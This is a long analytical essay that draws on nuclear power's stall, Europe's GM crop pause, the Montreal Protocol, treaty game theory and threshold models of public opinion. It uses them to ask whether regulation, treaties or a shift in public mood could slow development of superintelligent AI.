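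An industry can evidently stall even when most voters decline to stop it, as nuclear power did. In June 1976 Californians rejected a measure to halt nuclear construction by two to one, and voters in several other states rejected similar measures by about the same margin. California's legislature nevertheless passed a law that year blocking new nuclear sites until someone solved the problem of nuclear waste.

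### Countries that kept building

Nuclear power also stalled in parts of Western Europe. Austrians voted narrowly in 1978 not to switch on a reactor they had already built. Italy shut its plants after a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine, and West Germany began building no new reactors after 1982. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, finds that the disaster slowed the growth of nuclear power worldwide, mainly through longer construction delays in democracies. The effect was larger in countries with large fossil fuel reserves, which Qian takes as a sign of political capture by energy companies. But as in the United States, the decline had started before Chernobyl. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, dates the worldwide fall in new reactor construction to 1975.

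The French government, by contrast, responded to the oil crisis in 1974 with a huge reactor-building programme, and by 1990 reactors supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity. France had protesters too, and one died at a demonstration in 1977. But a single state-owned company bought all the reactors, built them to a few standard designs and could borrow with government backing. Opponents had far fewer opportunities to block a plant than in the United States.

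China connected its first reactor to the grid in 1991 and had more than fifty by 2024. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* treats China as a possible exception to the rule that reactors become more expensive as a country builds more of them. South Korea also reported falling costs, although outsiders can't check much of the Asian data. The rise in costs therefore came partly from how some countries built and regulated reactors, and other countries could avoid it.

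The United States began no new reactors between 1977 and 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. Planners had expected nuclear energy to power the century. Its share of the world's electricity instead fell from a peak of 17% in 1996 to around 10% by about 2019, according to DIW Berlin, though the technology is still in use.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

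Public alarm contributed more to Europe's pause on GM crops. In March 1996 the British government admitted, after years of assurances, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". The first American GM soya beans arrived that autumn, when Europeans had little faith in official advice about food. By 1999 large British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

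The EU stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998 without ever passing a law against them. Companies applied for approval through one member country, and if other countries objected, the governments took a weighted vote. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. These five of the fifteen governments held 30 of the 87 votes, which was enough to block approval because it needed 62. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could legally have approved crops when the governments deadlocked, but it held back until May 2004, when it allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn.

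Farmers in the Americas kept planting GM crops. Clive James, who compiled yearly figures for a group that promotes farm biotechnology, estimated that these crops covered 28 million hectares worldwide in 1998 and 81 million in 2004, about the area of France and Britain combined. The United States had 47.6 million hectares of the 2004 total, Argentina 16.2 million, Canada 5.4 million and Brazil 5 million. Spain, the main grower in the EU, had about 58,000 hectares, all planted with a maize that regulators had approved before the pause.

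The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about EU restrictions on genetically modified (GM) products. Three years later a WTO panel ruled that the EU's general halt on approvals between June 1999 and August 2003 had caused "undue delay", and that six EU countries had banned approved products without a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe. By then the EU had resumed approvals, but the exporters still lacked willing customers. European farmers planted very few GM crops, and in 2015 the EU gave its members an explicit right to forbid growing them on their land.

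European reluctance affected farming elsewhere when exporters needed European buyers. In 2004 the American seed company Monsanto shelved a GM wheat, partly because North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. But European livestock farmers needed cheap feed, so they kept buying GM soya from the Americas throughout the pause, when Europe had stopped approving new GM crops and grew almost none itself.

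### How friction builds up

Friction starts with veto points, which are bodies that can stop or delay a project by themselves, such as a court, a state licensing board or a group of governments with enough votes. A project that needs ten independent approvals, and has a 95% chance of getting each, has only about a 60% chance of getting all ten. Nobody has to intend that result, and each body may think its own demands are modest.

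Every delay then raises costs, which gives buyers a reason to wait. The power companies that stopped ordering reactors did so because they had watched other companies lose fortunes on unfinished plants and could use coal instead, not because they were taking a stand on nuclear safety. British supermarkets likewise had little to gain from GM ingredients and risked losing customers.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, can also slow a technology. In 2000 a GM maize that American regulators had approved only for animals turned up in taco shells, and the companies responsible later agreed to pay farmers about $110 million. But governments can limit liability when they want an industry to grow. A 1957 American law protected reactor owners from the full cost of a major accident, and without that law companies might have bought far fewer reactors.

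Friction also doesn't reliably slow the most harmful activities. Qian finds that the delays after Chernobyl kept older and less safe reactors running longer, and that countries with less nuclear capacity burned more coal. This supports Soares's doubt about whether regulation would burden the right activities.

### Whether AI could go the same way

The American nuclear stall is encouraging for anyone who hopes friction will slow AI. Reactor orders fell by 90% in two years, much faster than the decades Soares thought a regulator needs to make something effectively illegal. The country then went 36 years without starting construction on a reactor, which is within the three to five decades he wanted for alignment research. The stall happened in the country that led the industry, without a treaty or worldwide consensus.

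The biggest difficulty with the comparison is that a local ban would not protect people from a superintelligence that nobody can control. If California refuses a reactor, Californians are safe from that reactor, whatever France builds, but if California stops a company from building such a superintelligence and another company builds one in Texas or China, Californians are no safer. Friction can greatly reduce the number of reactors or GM fields and still leave hundreds of reactors and 81 million hectares of GM crops, while a single superintelligence project in one permissive place could be enough to cause the harm.

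AI developers can also move more easily. A reactor has to be within reach of its customers, whereas a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another. Data centres need land, permits and a great deal of electricity, which gives local opponents ways to block them, and AI laws and lawsuits since 2023 have added more. But blocking a project in one place may only move it to a friendlier one.

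Market conditions also matter. Nuclear power met its strongest resistance just as its customers found they needed less electricity. AI companies have eager customers, and their data centres are now helping to revive nuclear power. According to a discussion at Harvard's Belfer Center, Microsoft wants to reopen Three Mile Island to power its data centres. Even so, old obstacles can remain after the mood changes. Nathrath argues in *Nuclear legitimacy is back, but geopolitical fragmentation limits deployment* that Europe's new political enthusiasm in 2026 is not enough by itself to get reactors built.

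Grace objects to treating temporary delays as worthless, and that seems right. The value of a local delay depends on how far ahead the leader is. If friction delayed the leading country's developers by two years and their nearest foreign rivals were five years behind, the world would reach dangerous systems about two years later. If the rivals were six months behind and met no resistance at home, the world would gain only about six months, and the rivals would take the lead.

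## 1974 to 1992: the ozone treaty and how many governments had to join

When one country restrains an industry by itself, production can move abroad, as it did after the United States limited ozone-destroying chemicals in the 1970s. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which Soares had in mind when he said there was precedent for countries acting together, largely solved that problem. It began with about two dozen governments and eventually included all of them, so it is a good case for studying how many have to join before the rest follow.

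### Spray cans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that neither burn nor poison people. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. Because CFCs are so stable, almost nothing destroys them near the ground. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

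American shoppers and companies reacted faster than the government. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other big companies followed. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) estimates that this put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. DuPont made more than half of America's CFCs and had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. Its spokesmen warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans, but the company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and in 1978 the federal government banned nearly all of them.

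European governments rejected the American approach, and their companies went on selling CFCs for sprays. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the US spray ban. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in their use in American sprays. Hammitt (2009), in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, describes the national spray-can bans as inadequate.

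Public attention had faded by then. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses, and DuPont helped organise a lobby of producers and users against it. Maxwell and Briscoe think the lobby was hardly necessary, because people had lost interest once the sprays were gone. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences lowered the predicted loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%. The Reagan administration had little sympathy for new rules, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

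### The ozone hole and DuPont's change of position

In March 1985 governments meeting in Vienna agreed to cooperate on ozone research. Their convention set no limits on CFCs, which disappointed many people, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. That spring British scientists reported that September and October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen about 40% below those of the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Satellites had been passing over the hole for years, but their computers automatically rejected such low readings as errors. Benedick, the former chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that most scientists still considered the hole an anomaly during the treaty talks and that it might have had natural causes.

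Meanwhile a lawsuit was forcing the American government to decide whether to regulate CFCs. A 1977 law let the EPA regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer, without waiting for proof. In 1980 the agency formally found that CFCs from refrigerators and air conditioners were a danger, but took no further action. The environmental group NRDC sued and won a settlement that required a decision by 1986. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the Reagan administration knew that without a treaty American companies would be the only ones facing a ban.

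DuPont's managers had the same worry. In June 1986 two of the company's scientists modelled continued growth in CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September the industry lobby publicly backed international limits, and DuPont followed.

They also had commercial reasons. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity whose price, after inflation, had not risen for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay that price while CFCs were available, so the new market depended on governments taking CFCs off the market. Most buyers would hardly notice the higher price, because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Maxwell and Briscoe use the phrase "the green and the greedy" for this kind of alliance between environmentalists and companies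 that stand to profit.

Historians disagree about how much the existence of substitutes explains DuPont's decision. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* points out that the company had identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000) argues that substitutes were not readily available, since DuPont had abandoned the research and resumed it only in 1986. Both accounts can be right, because the company knew which chemicals might work but had no reason to build factories for them until it expected limits on CFCs.

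### Two dozen signatures

Formal negotiations on limits began in December 1986. The United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and a few others wanted strong controls. The European Community (then twelve countries), Japan and the Soviet Union opposed them. Benedick recalls coming across an official European negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC manufacturer. Some American officials tried to weaken their own side's position and suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, but Reagan overruled them.

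In September 1987 about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, according to a Macmillan textbook. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the century. DuPont preferred this compromise to the faster phase-out it feared from Congress or the EPA.

The Protocol had a minimum participation clause, a rule that a treaty binds nobody until enough countries have ratified it. The clause required eleven ratifications, from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals it controlled in 1986. The treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1990), defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Eleven is a very small share of the world's governments, but any group of countries with more than a third of consumption could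 stop the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. The Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989.

By then the science was much firmer. Measurements from aircraft over Antarctica, taken while diplomats were finishing the treaty, had provided strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had declined by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* records that DuPont's chairman had been telling senators that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". Within a week of the panel's report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

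In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. They could tighten the schedule quickly because a two-thirds vote of the members could speed up the cuts for everyone, including those that had voted against it.

### Bringing in China and India

Early in the talks, an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Industrial countries did use more than 80% of the world's CFCs. But DeSombre cites an estimate from the time that India and China alone would account for a third of world consumption by 2008, enough to ruin the treaty's results if the two countries stayed out.

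The Protocol gave developing countries that used little CFC per person an extra ten years to comply. It also barred members from trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty. This put pressure on countries that imported CFCs, but China and India could make their own, and together they might have supplied other countries that stayed out. By the time of the London talks, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major developing users that had joined.

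In London, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of giving up these chemicals. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee, and a measure put to a vote needs a majority of each group. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The amendment that established the fund took effect on 10 August 1992, according to a United Nations handbook. By early 1999, rich countries had contributed more than $847 million. The Protocol had 196 members when East Timor ratified it in 2009, including every country in the world at the time.

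The restraint has mostly held, with some cheating. In 1996 China asked the fund to pay for converting a factory that made halons, fire-fighting gases also covered by the Protocol, while it was building other halon factories. The fund then stopped paying for such conversions. In the 1990s high American taxes on CFCs encouraged smuggling, and industry estimates suggested that up to 20% of the CFCs then in use might have come from the black market. Years later, according to The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol*, scientists noticed an unexpected rise in a banned CFC and traced illegal production to China. They could do this because CFCs remain in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. The Soviet germ weapons programme left no such trace for foreign scientists to find. By 2005, according to Benedick, the ozone layer was slowly beginning to recover.

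### Where the public was alarmed

Most of the consumers who gave up CFC sprays in 1975 were American, and their worry did not last. Pielke, drawing on the UN's history of the issue, reports very little press coverage of it in the United States, Britain, China or the Soviet Union between 1977 and 1985. In a poll taken just after the treaty was signed, Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems, behind contaminated tap water, and fewer than half expressed serious concern. Benedick says that most governments and peoples outside the countries already arguing over CFCs were "unaware or indifferent".

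Concern about the environment in general peaked in the United States in 1989, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill and two years after the Montreal Protocol, according to Gallup (2000). Even in 1990, only 43% of Americans worried a great deal about the ozone layer, compared with 64% for polluted rivers and lakes, according to figures in Pew Research Center's *Americans Support Action on Global Warming* (1997).

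Pielke concludes that public opinion was not an important cause of the treaty. But Maxwell and Briscoe think the image of a hole in the sky frightened people in a way that gradual ozone loss could not have, and that this fear drove the negotiations while the science was still uncertain. The poll counts against the idea that governments acted because voters put ozone near the top of their concerns, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, since a problem can rank fourteenth and still worry tens of millions of people.

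The earlier alarm probably mattered more than either account suggests. It helped produce the 1977 law, which NRDC used to force a decision nearly ten years later, when most people had stopped thinking about ozone. The aerosol ban had also left American producers with overcapacity and thin profits, which made substitutes more attractive to them. So a mood shift in one country seems to have helped a great deal, partly because the law outlasted it. But the treaty did not need a worldwide mood shift to begin or to bring in China and India.

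### The smallest group that gains

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) gives a simple way to think about how many parties an agreement needs. He starts with ice hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but went without one because the others did. Some feared that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind.

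Schelling then considered a group of people who each face the same choice between restraint and carrying on. Each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, but benefits when more of the others show restraint. He used *k* for the smallest number of people who would gain from restraining themselves together even if nobody else joined them. They may resent the outsiders, who benefit without restraining themselves, but they are still better off than if nobody had acted. If *k* equals the size of the whole group, the only agreement worth making is one that includes everyone, which he called "the coalition of the whole".

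The size of *k* depends on the problem. Whaling crews who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to share the cost, no matter how many others refuse to pay. The number who refuse matters when the crews want to stop overhunting, because if enough ships hunt without limit, the rest gain nothing by holding back, however many of them agree to it.

### Why treaties tend to stay small

No world police force makes governments keep their promises, so *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) analyzes treaties that hold together without one. In a self-enforcing treaty, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) includes a version of the analysis that needs only simple arithmetic.

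Suppose that all countries are alike. Restraint costs a country *c* and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of *b*. The benefit *b* is smaller than *c*, so no country would act alone. If *k* countries sign a treaty and restrain themselves, the results are:

- each member gets *kb* − *c*
- each outsider gets *kb*

The members gain from restraint only if there are enough of them for *kb* to cover *c*. The stable treaty has the smallest whole number of members for which *kb* is at least *c*. (If the two are exactly equal, the members are indifferent, and Barrett's version needs one more.)

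Take ten countries, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 2.5:

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – |

The stable treaty has three members. If one left, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would give up and everyone would get zero. Each member stays because leaving would forfeit its own gain of 0.5. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it gets 3 by staying out and would get only 1.5 inside. The ten countries together gain 22.5 from this treaty, compared with 75 if all joined.

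All ten countries could not hold the treaty together by threatening to abandon it if anyone left. If one did leave, the other nine would each get 6.5 by carrying on and nothing by abandoning the treaty, so they would be better off carrying on. The country thinking of leaving knows this, and it would get 9 outside compared with 7.5 inside. Barrett accepts only threats that the remaining countries would want to carry out, since governments can always renegotiate.

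A minimum participation clause helps countries reach the stable number. If the treaty takes effect only after three ratifications, the first two countries to ratify don't risk restraining themselves at a loss. A clause requiring all ten has the same problem as the threat. Any refusal is supposed to sink the treaty, but the other nine would then want to rewrite the clause and go ahead without the tenth.

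Barrett concludes that treaties with many members are stable only when there is little to gain from them. If *b* is 1 and *c* is 149, a treaty among 150 countries is stable because if any country left, restraint would no longer benefit the rest. But each country gains only 1 from the treaty.

In this model, public opinion can change how much a government thinks it has to gain, *b*. If alarm raised *b* from 1 to 2 in every country, a treaty would be worthwhile with only two members, and the stable treaty would shrink from three members to two. If alarm raised *b* above 2.5, every country would act alone, without needing a treaty. A strong enough worldwide mood shift therefore makes restraint much easier in this model, but a moderate one may only give countries more reason to leave restraint to others.

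Barrett thinks ozone was a case of the second kind for rich countries, because the benefits of a ban were so large compared with its costs that each industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. This account fits 1988 better than 1986, when Europe and Japan were still resisting. Costs fell faster than most people had expected, partly because the treaty guaranteed a market for substitutes. An agreement can therefore change the numbers in the model after it begins.

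Real countries also differ greatly in size and what they stand to lose, as Barrett acknowledges. In later work he showed that patient governments can sustain a larger treaty if they believe that one country's departure would leave a much smaller treaty, though it is not obvious why they would believe that. Harstad and Kessler (2024) add domestic politics in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*. Politicians often want future governments to protect the environment but are tempted to put off the costs while they are in office. Harstad and Kessler find that more countries sign when a treaty takes advantage of this conflict.

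### How trade limits and payments enlarge a treaty

In the ten-country example, a country that joins pays 2.5 and gets back only 1 from its own restraint, a net loss of 1.5. If members refuse to trade certain goods with outsiders, a country is better off joining when it would lose more than 1.5 in trade by staying out.

That loss grows with the treaty, since each new member closes another market. If an outsider loses 0.2 for every member, it loses 1.4 when there are seven members, which is not quite enough to make it join, and 1.6 when there are eight, which is enough. The ninth and tenth countries then join for their own benefit, and once all ten are in, none gains by leaving. Eight is a tipping point, and a minimum participation clause set at eight could help countries reach it. But outsiders will not believe the threat unless the members are willing to give up the trade themselves.

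Restricting trade in CFCs did little harm to members of the ozone treaty, because they were giving up the chemicals anyway. The restrictions also made it harder for producers to move to a country outside the treaty and sell back to members, a problem that had undermined the American spray-can ban. Barrett credits the trade limits with deterring countries from staying out. DeSombre's account of China and India shows that the limits failed to deter countries with their own factories and large home markets, which had much less to lose by staying out.

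Side payments can bring in such a country. Suppose one of the ten is poor and values each country's restraint at only 0.2, while its own restraint would still cost it 2.5. Even the largest trade threat may not move it. But its restraint is worth 1 to each of the other nine, so they can pay its whole cost, at less than 0.3 each, and still be much better off. The Multilateral Fund did roughly this. Payments also give a country a reason to build more factories first so that it can charge more for closing them, as happened with the Chinese halon plants.

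Both methods depend on how much restraint costs. Maxwell and Briscoe expected climate treaties to be more difficult because the costs of cutting carbon emissions would fall heavily on particular industries.

### When one holdout is enough

Damage to the ozone layer depends on total CFC emissions, so a country responsible for 1% of emissions does roughly 1% of the damage if it refuses to join. The Protocol could therefore start with countries that accounted for two-thirds of consumption and do some good immediately, while diplomats spent years persuading the rest. The Antarctic hole appeared only after chlorine passed a certain concentration, so ozone loss was not strictly proportional to emissions, but every tonne not released still made it less likely that the world would pass another such threshold.

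Some dangers depend much less on the total, because one party can cause nearly all of the harm. Smallpox was a danger of this kind. As long as the virus was spreading in one country, it could return to all the others, so the eradication campaign had to succeed in every country that still had the disease. The last natural outbreak was in Somalia in 1977. Other examples would be a laboratory that releases an engineered plague or a developer that builds a superintelligence nobody can control.

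These two kinds of danger differ partly in degree. Suppose each party that refuses to stop has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. Ten holdouts make a catastrophe about 65% likely, and five make it about 41% likely, so persuading half of them is well worth doing. If each holdout instead has a 90% chance, two make a catastrophe 99% likely and one still makes it 90% likely, so almost all the benefit comes from persuading the last one.

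The incentive to cheat is also different when a single holdout can cause a disaster. Suppose three countries can build a dangerous technology. Each would lose 2.5 by giving it up and 10 in a disaster. If two have stopped, the third is better off stopping too, because continuing would cause a disaster that it would also suffer. With CFCs, a country could continue and still benefit from the others' restraint. But if the third country expects one of the others to continue, stopping only adds 2.5 to its losses. It is therefore stable for all three to stop or for none to, and which happens depends on whether they trust each other to stop.

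This reasoning depends on all three governments believing in the danger. If one of them thinks a disaster is so unlikely that the expected loss is only 1, it will continue unless others pay or force it to stop. The belief of every capable government therefore matters more here than it did for ozone, where the treaty could begin without China and India.

Even so, only the parties able to cause the harm have to agree. If there are three such parties, Schelling's "coalition of the whole" has three members. A country that cannot build the technology cannot break the agreement by building it, whatever its people think. Public opinion in the capable countries matters if it affects what their governments or companies do.

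However, the number of parties able to build a dangerous technology can grow. If the technology becomes cheaper and easier to copy, an agreement that once needed three governments may need ten a few years later, unless the first three can keep the necessary equipment or knowledge from spreading. If private groups could eventually build it at home, governments would also have to find and stop them. Widespread public agreement would help greatly with that, because people who believe in the danger are more likely to obey a rule and to report those who break it. It still could not guarantee safety, since a single group that disagreed might be enough to cause the harm.

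## How public moods change: models and experiments from 1972 to 2018

American worry about spray cans was brief, but it helped produce a law that still mattered ten years later. Anyone counting on a larger mood shift over AI needs to know when it will come, how many people it has to reach and how long it will last. Social scientists have studied these questions since the 1970s. They can explain fairly well why moods change suddenly, but their explanations also imply that nobody can reliably predict when a change will happen.

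### One hundred people in a square

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The risk of arrest falls as more people riot, so cautious people have higher thresholds than reckless ones. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99.

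The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first window would still break, but nobody else would join. A reporter would probably describe a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

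Granovetter's general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. If 60% are rioting now, the rioters at the next step will be everyone with a threshold of 60% or less. The crowd stops growing when r = F(r).

Granovetter found a similar result with a less artificial crowd, whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When most people were close to the average, about six of the 100 ended up rioting. When he widened the spread slightly, past a standard deviation of about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100. The average had not changed, so a poll of average willingness to act would have missed the difference.

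Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Suppose a city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. In 37% of crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0%, so no one starts a riot. In another 14%, one person does but nobody has a threshold of 1%, so that person riots alone. More than half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city may produce large riots.

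Real people do not follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the group's behaviour more predictable. In the stalled crowd, if either of the two people with threshold 2 joined on impulse, the other would follow and the riot would spread to everyone. Public moods are therefore probably less sensitive to small differences in thresholds than the original example suggests, but a society close to a sudden change can still look much like one that is far from it.

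### Views people keep to themselves

Revolutions are an extreme case, and even the people with the most at stake often fail to see them coming. Kuran (1989) recalls in *Sparks and prairie fires* that the CIA judged the Shah of Iran very secure in September 1977, 16 months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, publicly predicted the Shah's fall but told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In early 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin predicted in Switzerland that people his age would die before the revolution came to Russia.

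Kuran argues that people who dislike a government often pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. In his model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for what they say in public against the discomfort of being dishonest. He told Yascha Mounk in an interview that this discomfort varies from person to person.

A simplified version shows where thresholds might come from. Let *x* measure how much a person privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of people whom that person expects to support it openly. If company and honesty count equally, the two choices are worth:

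- backing the government: (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*)
- backing the opposition: *S* + *x*

Opposition is the better choice when *S* is greater than 1 − *x*. Someone with *x* = 0.9 speaks out if they expect more than 10% of people to do so, while someone with *x* = 0.6 waits until they expect more than 40%. If everyone is at 0.6, the government can have unanimous public support even though everyone privately prefers the opposition. If an event then convinced them that half the country was about to switch sides, they would all switch.

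Kuran gives influential people more weight, so an army officer in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote area. Soares wondered whether the mood had to shift among the public or only among decision-makers, and Kuran's account allows for the smaller shift.

What people know about one another also matters. Suppose six senators would each support an unpopular bill if the other five did. An aide tells each of them privately that all six are willing. Each now knows that there are enough supporters, but not whether the others know it, and so may still expect to support the bill alone. If the aide tells all six together, that doubt disappears. Economists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies and widely watched advertisements are useful partly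 because they create common knowledge.

Soares described American politicians who were alarmed about AI in private but afraid to say so. If there are many of them, a few public statements could accomplish more than a much larger number of private briefings. But this works only if the alarm already exists, and outsiders can't tell politicians who are hiding their alarm from those who are simply unworried. Ordinary people outside dictatorships also misjudge how many others share their views, including how many support action on climate change.

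The same difficulty makes Kuran's theory hard to test. After a revolution, people have reasons to exaggerate how long they had opposed the old government, and historians can find plenty of grievances to explain its fall. His three main cases, the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions, all succeeded. To estimate how often hidden opposition comes into the open, researchers would also need to study governments that survived for decades despite it.

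### A naming game with a committed minority

Thresholds and hidden views are hard to observe in a country, so for *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) built small online communities where they could control how many people pushed for change. They recruited 194 people and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired group members at random and showed both partners a picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for the face, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't.

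Centola and colleagues assigned players to groups at random. Players saw only their own and their partners' choices and did not know how large the group was, but every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, people working for the experiment who always used the same alternative name, and varied the confederates' share of the group.

In each of five pairs of groups, one group had a committed minority below 25% and the other had one between 25% and 31%. All five smaller minorities failed, and by the last round an average of 6% of the ordinary players in those groups used the new name. All five larger minorities won over most of the other players. Where the minority was 25% to 27% of the group, between 72% and 100% of the other players adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%.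 In one pair, the two minorities differed by one person.

In a computer model where players chose the name that had worked best in about their last twelve rounds, the tipping point for large populations was 24.3%. Other researchers had proposed figures from 10% to 40%. The experiment counts against 10% in this setting, but Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not universal. For example, the required minority grows if players remember more of the past.

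Centola has applied the result to much harder cases. In Research Live's *Tip the balance*, he suggests that a few more committed people could be enough to eliminate sexism from office culture. But the players in the experiment were only naming a face. They had no reason to prefer one name, nobody was committed to defending the old one, and no industry profited from it. When the researchers simulated players with a bias towards the established name, the minority needed to be only slightly larger, but a simulated bias is much weaker than an organised opponent with money and lawyers.

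The naming experiment also differs from AI because each player wanted to match the others, so once enough people had changed, changing was in everyone's interest. Companies in a race may face the opposite incentive, because a company can gain more customers by continuing as more of its competitors stop. Schelling's hockey players needed a rule for a similar reason. The experiment provides good evidence that conventions can tip, but little evidence about whether 25% of voters could change national policy, and even less about whether they could make rival companies stop.

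The 25% also refers to people who never waver. That is far more demanding than agreeing with a statement in a poll.

### How norms spread among governments

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) proposed a tipping point for states rather than individuals, twenty years before the naming experiment. It describes how an international norm, a shared expectation about how governments should behave, gains acceptance. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. If enough agree, others follow quickly because they want approval or fear looking backward. Eventually people stop arguing about the norm.

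"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" (1998) suggests that a norm rarely starts to spread rapidly among states before about a third of them have adopted it. Its main example is women's right to vote. Twenty states accepted it between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from campaigners at home. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including countries with no domestic pressure. The campaign against land mines moved much faster. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and 124 signed the treaty that December.

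This is rather weak evidence for a numerical threshold. Finnemore and Sikkink call the hypothesis tentative and note that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when. Both examples are successes, and in any success an observer can find a date when a third of states had joined. Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest that the number of ratifications a treaty requires is a rough guide to its critical mass. The NPT required 43 ratifications, about a third of the UN's members at the time, but the Montreal Protocol required only eleven.

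Their point about which states join is more useful. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain were critical to banning land mines because they produced them, while a country that neither made nor used mines was not. A state can also matter because others admire it, as they did South Africa under Nelson Mandela. Some critical states can refuse to join without stopping the norm from spreading. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the mine treaty. Petrova goes further and argues that a norm can sometimes spread because great powers oppose it.

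Signatures did not make the mine ban secure. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty, because Russia had never joined and had used mines heavily in Ukraine. A ban on superintelligence would depend most on the states that could build it or supply the necessary equipment.

### Accidents and fading attention

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a danger. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019) explain in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* that such events can reveal future harms, mobilise people and open a "window of opportunity" for new policy, though they work differently in different fields.

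The idea of a window comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport, and concluded that problems, proposals and political conditions develop more or less separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years while nobody else cares. Policy changes when a problem gets attention, an acceptable proposal exists and politicians have a reason to act, all at the same time.

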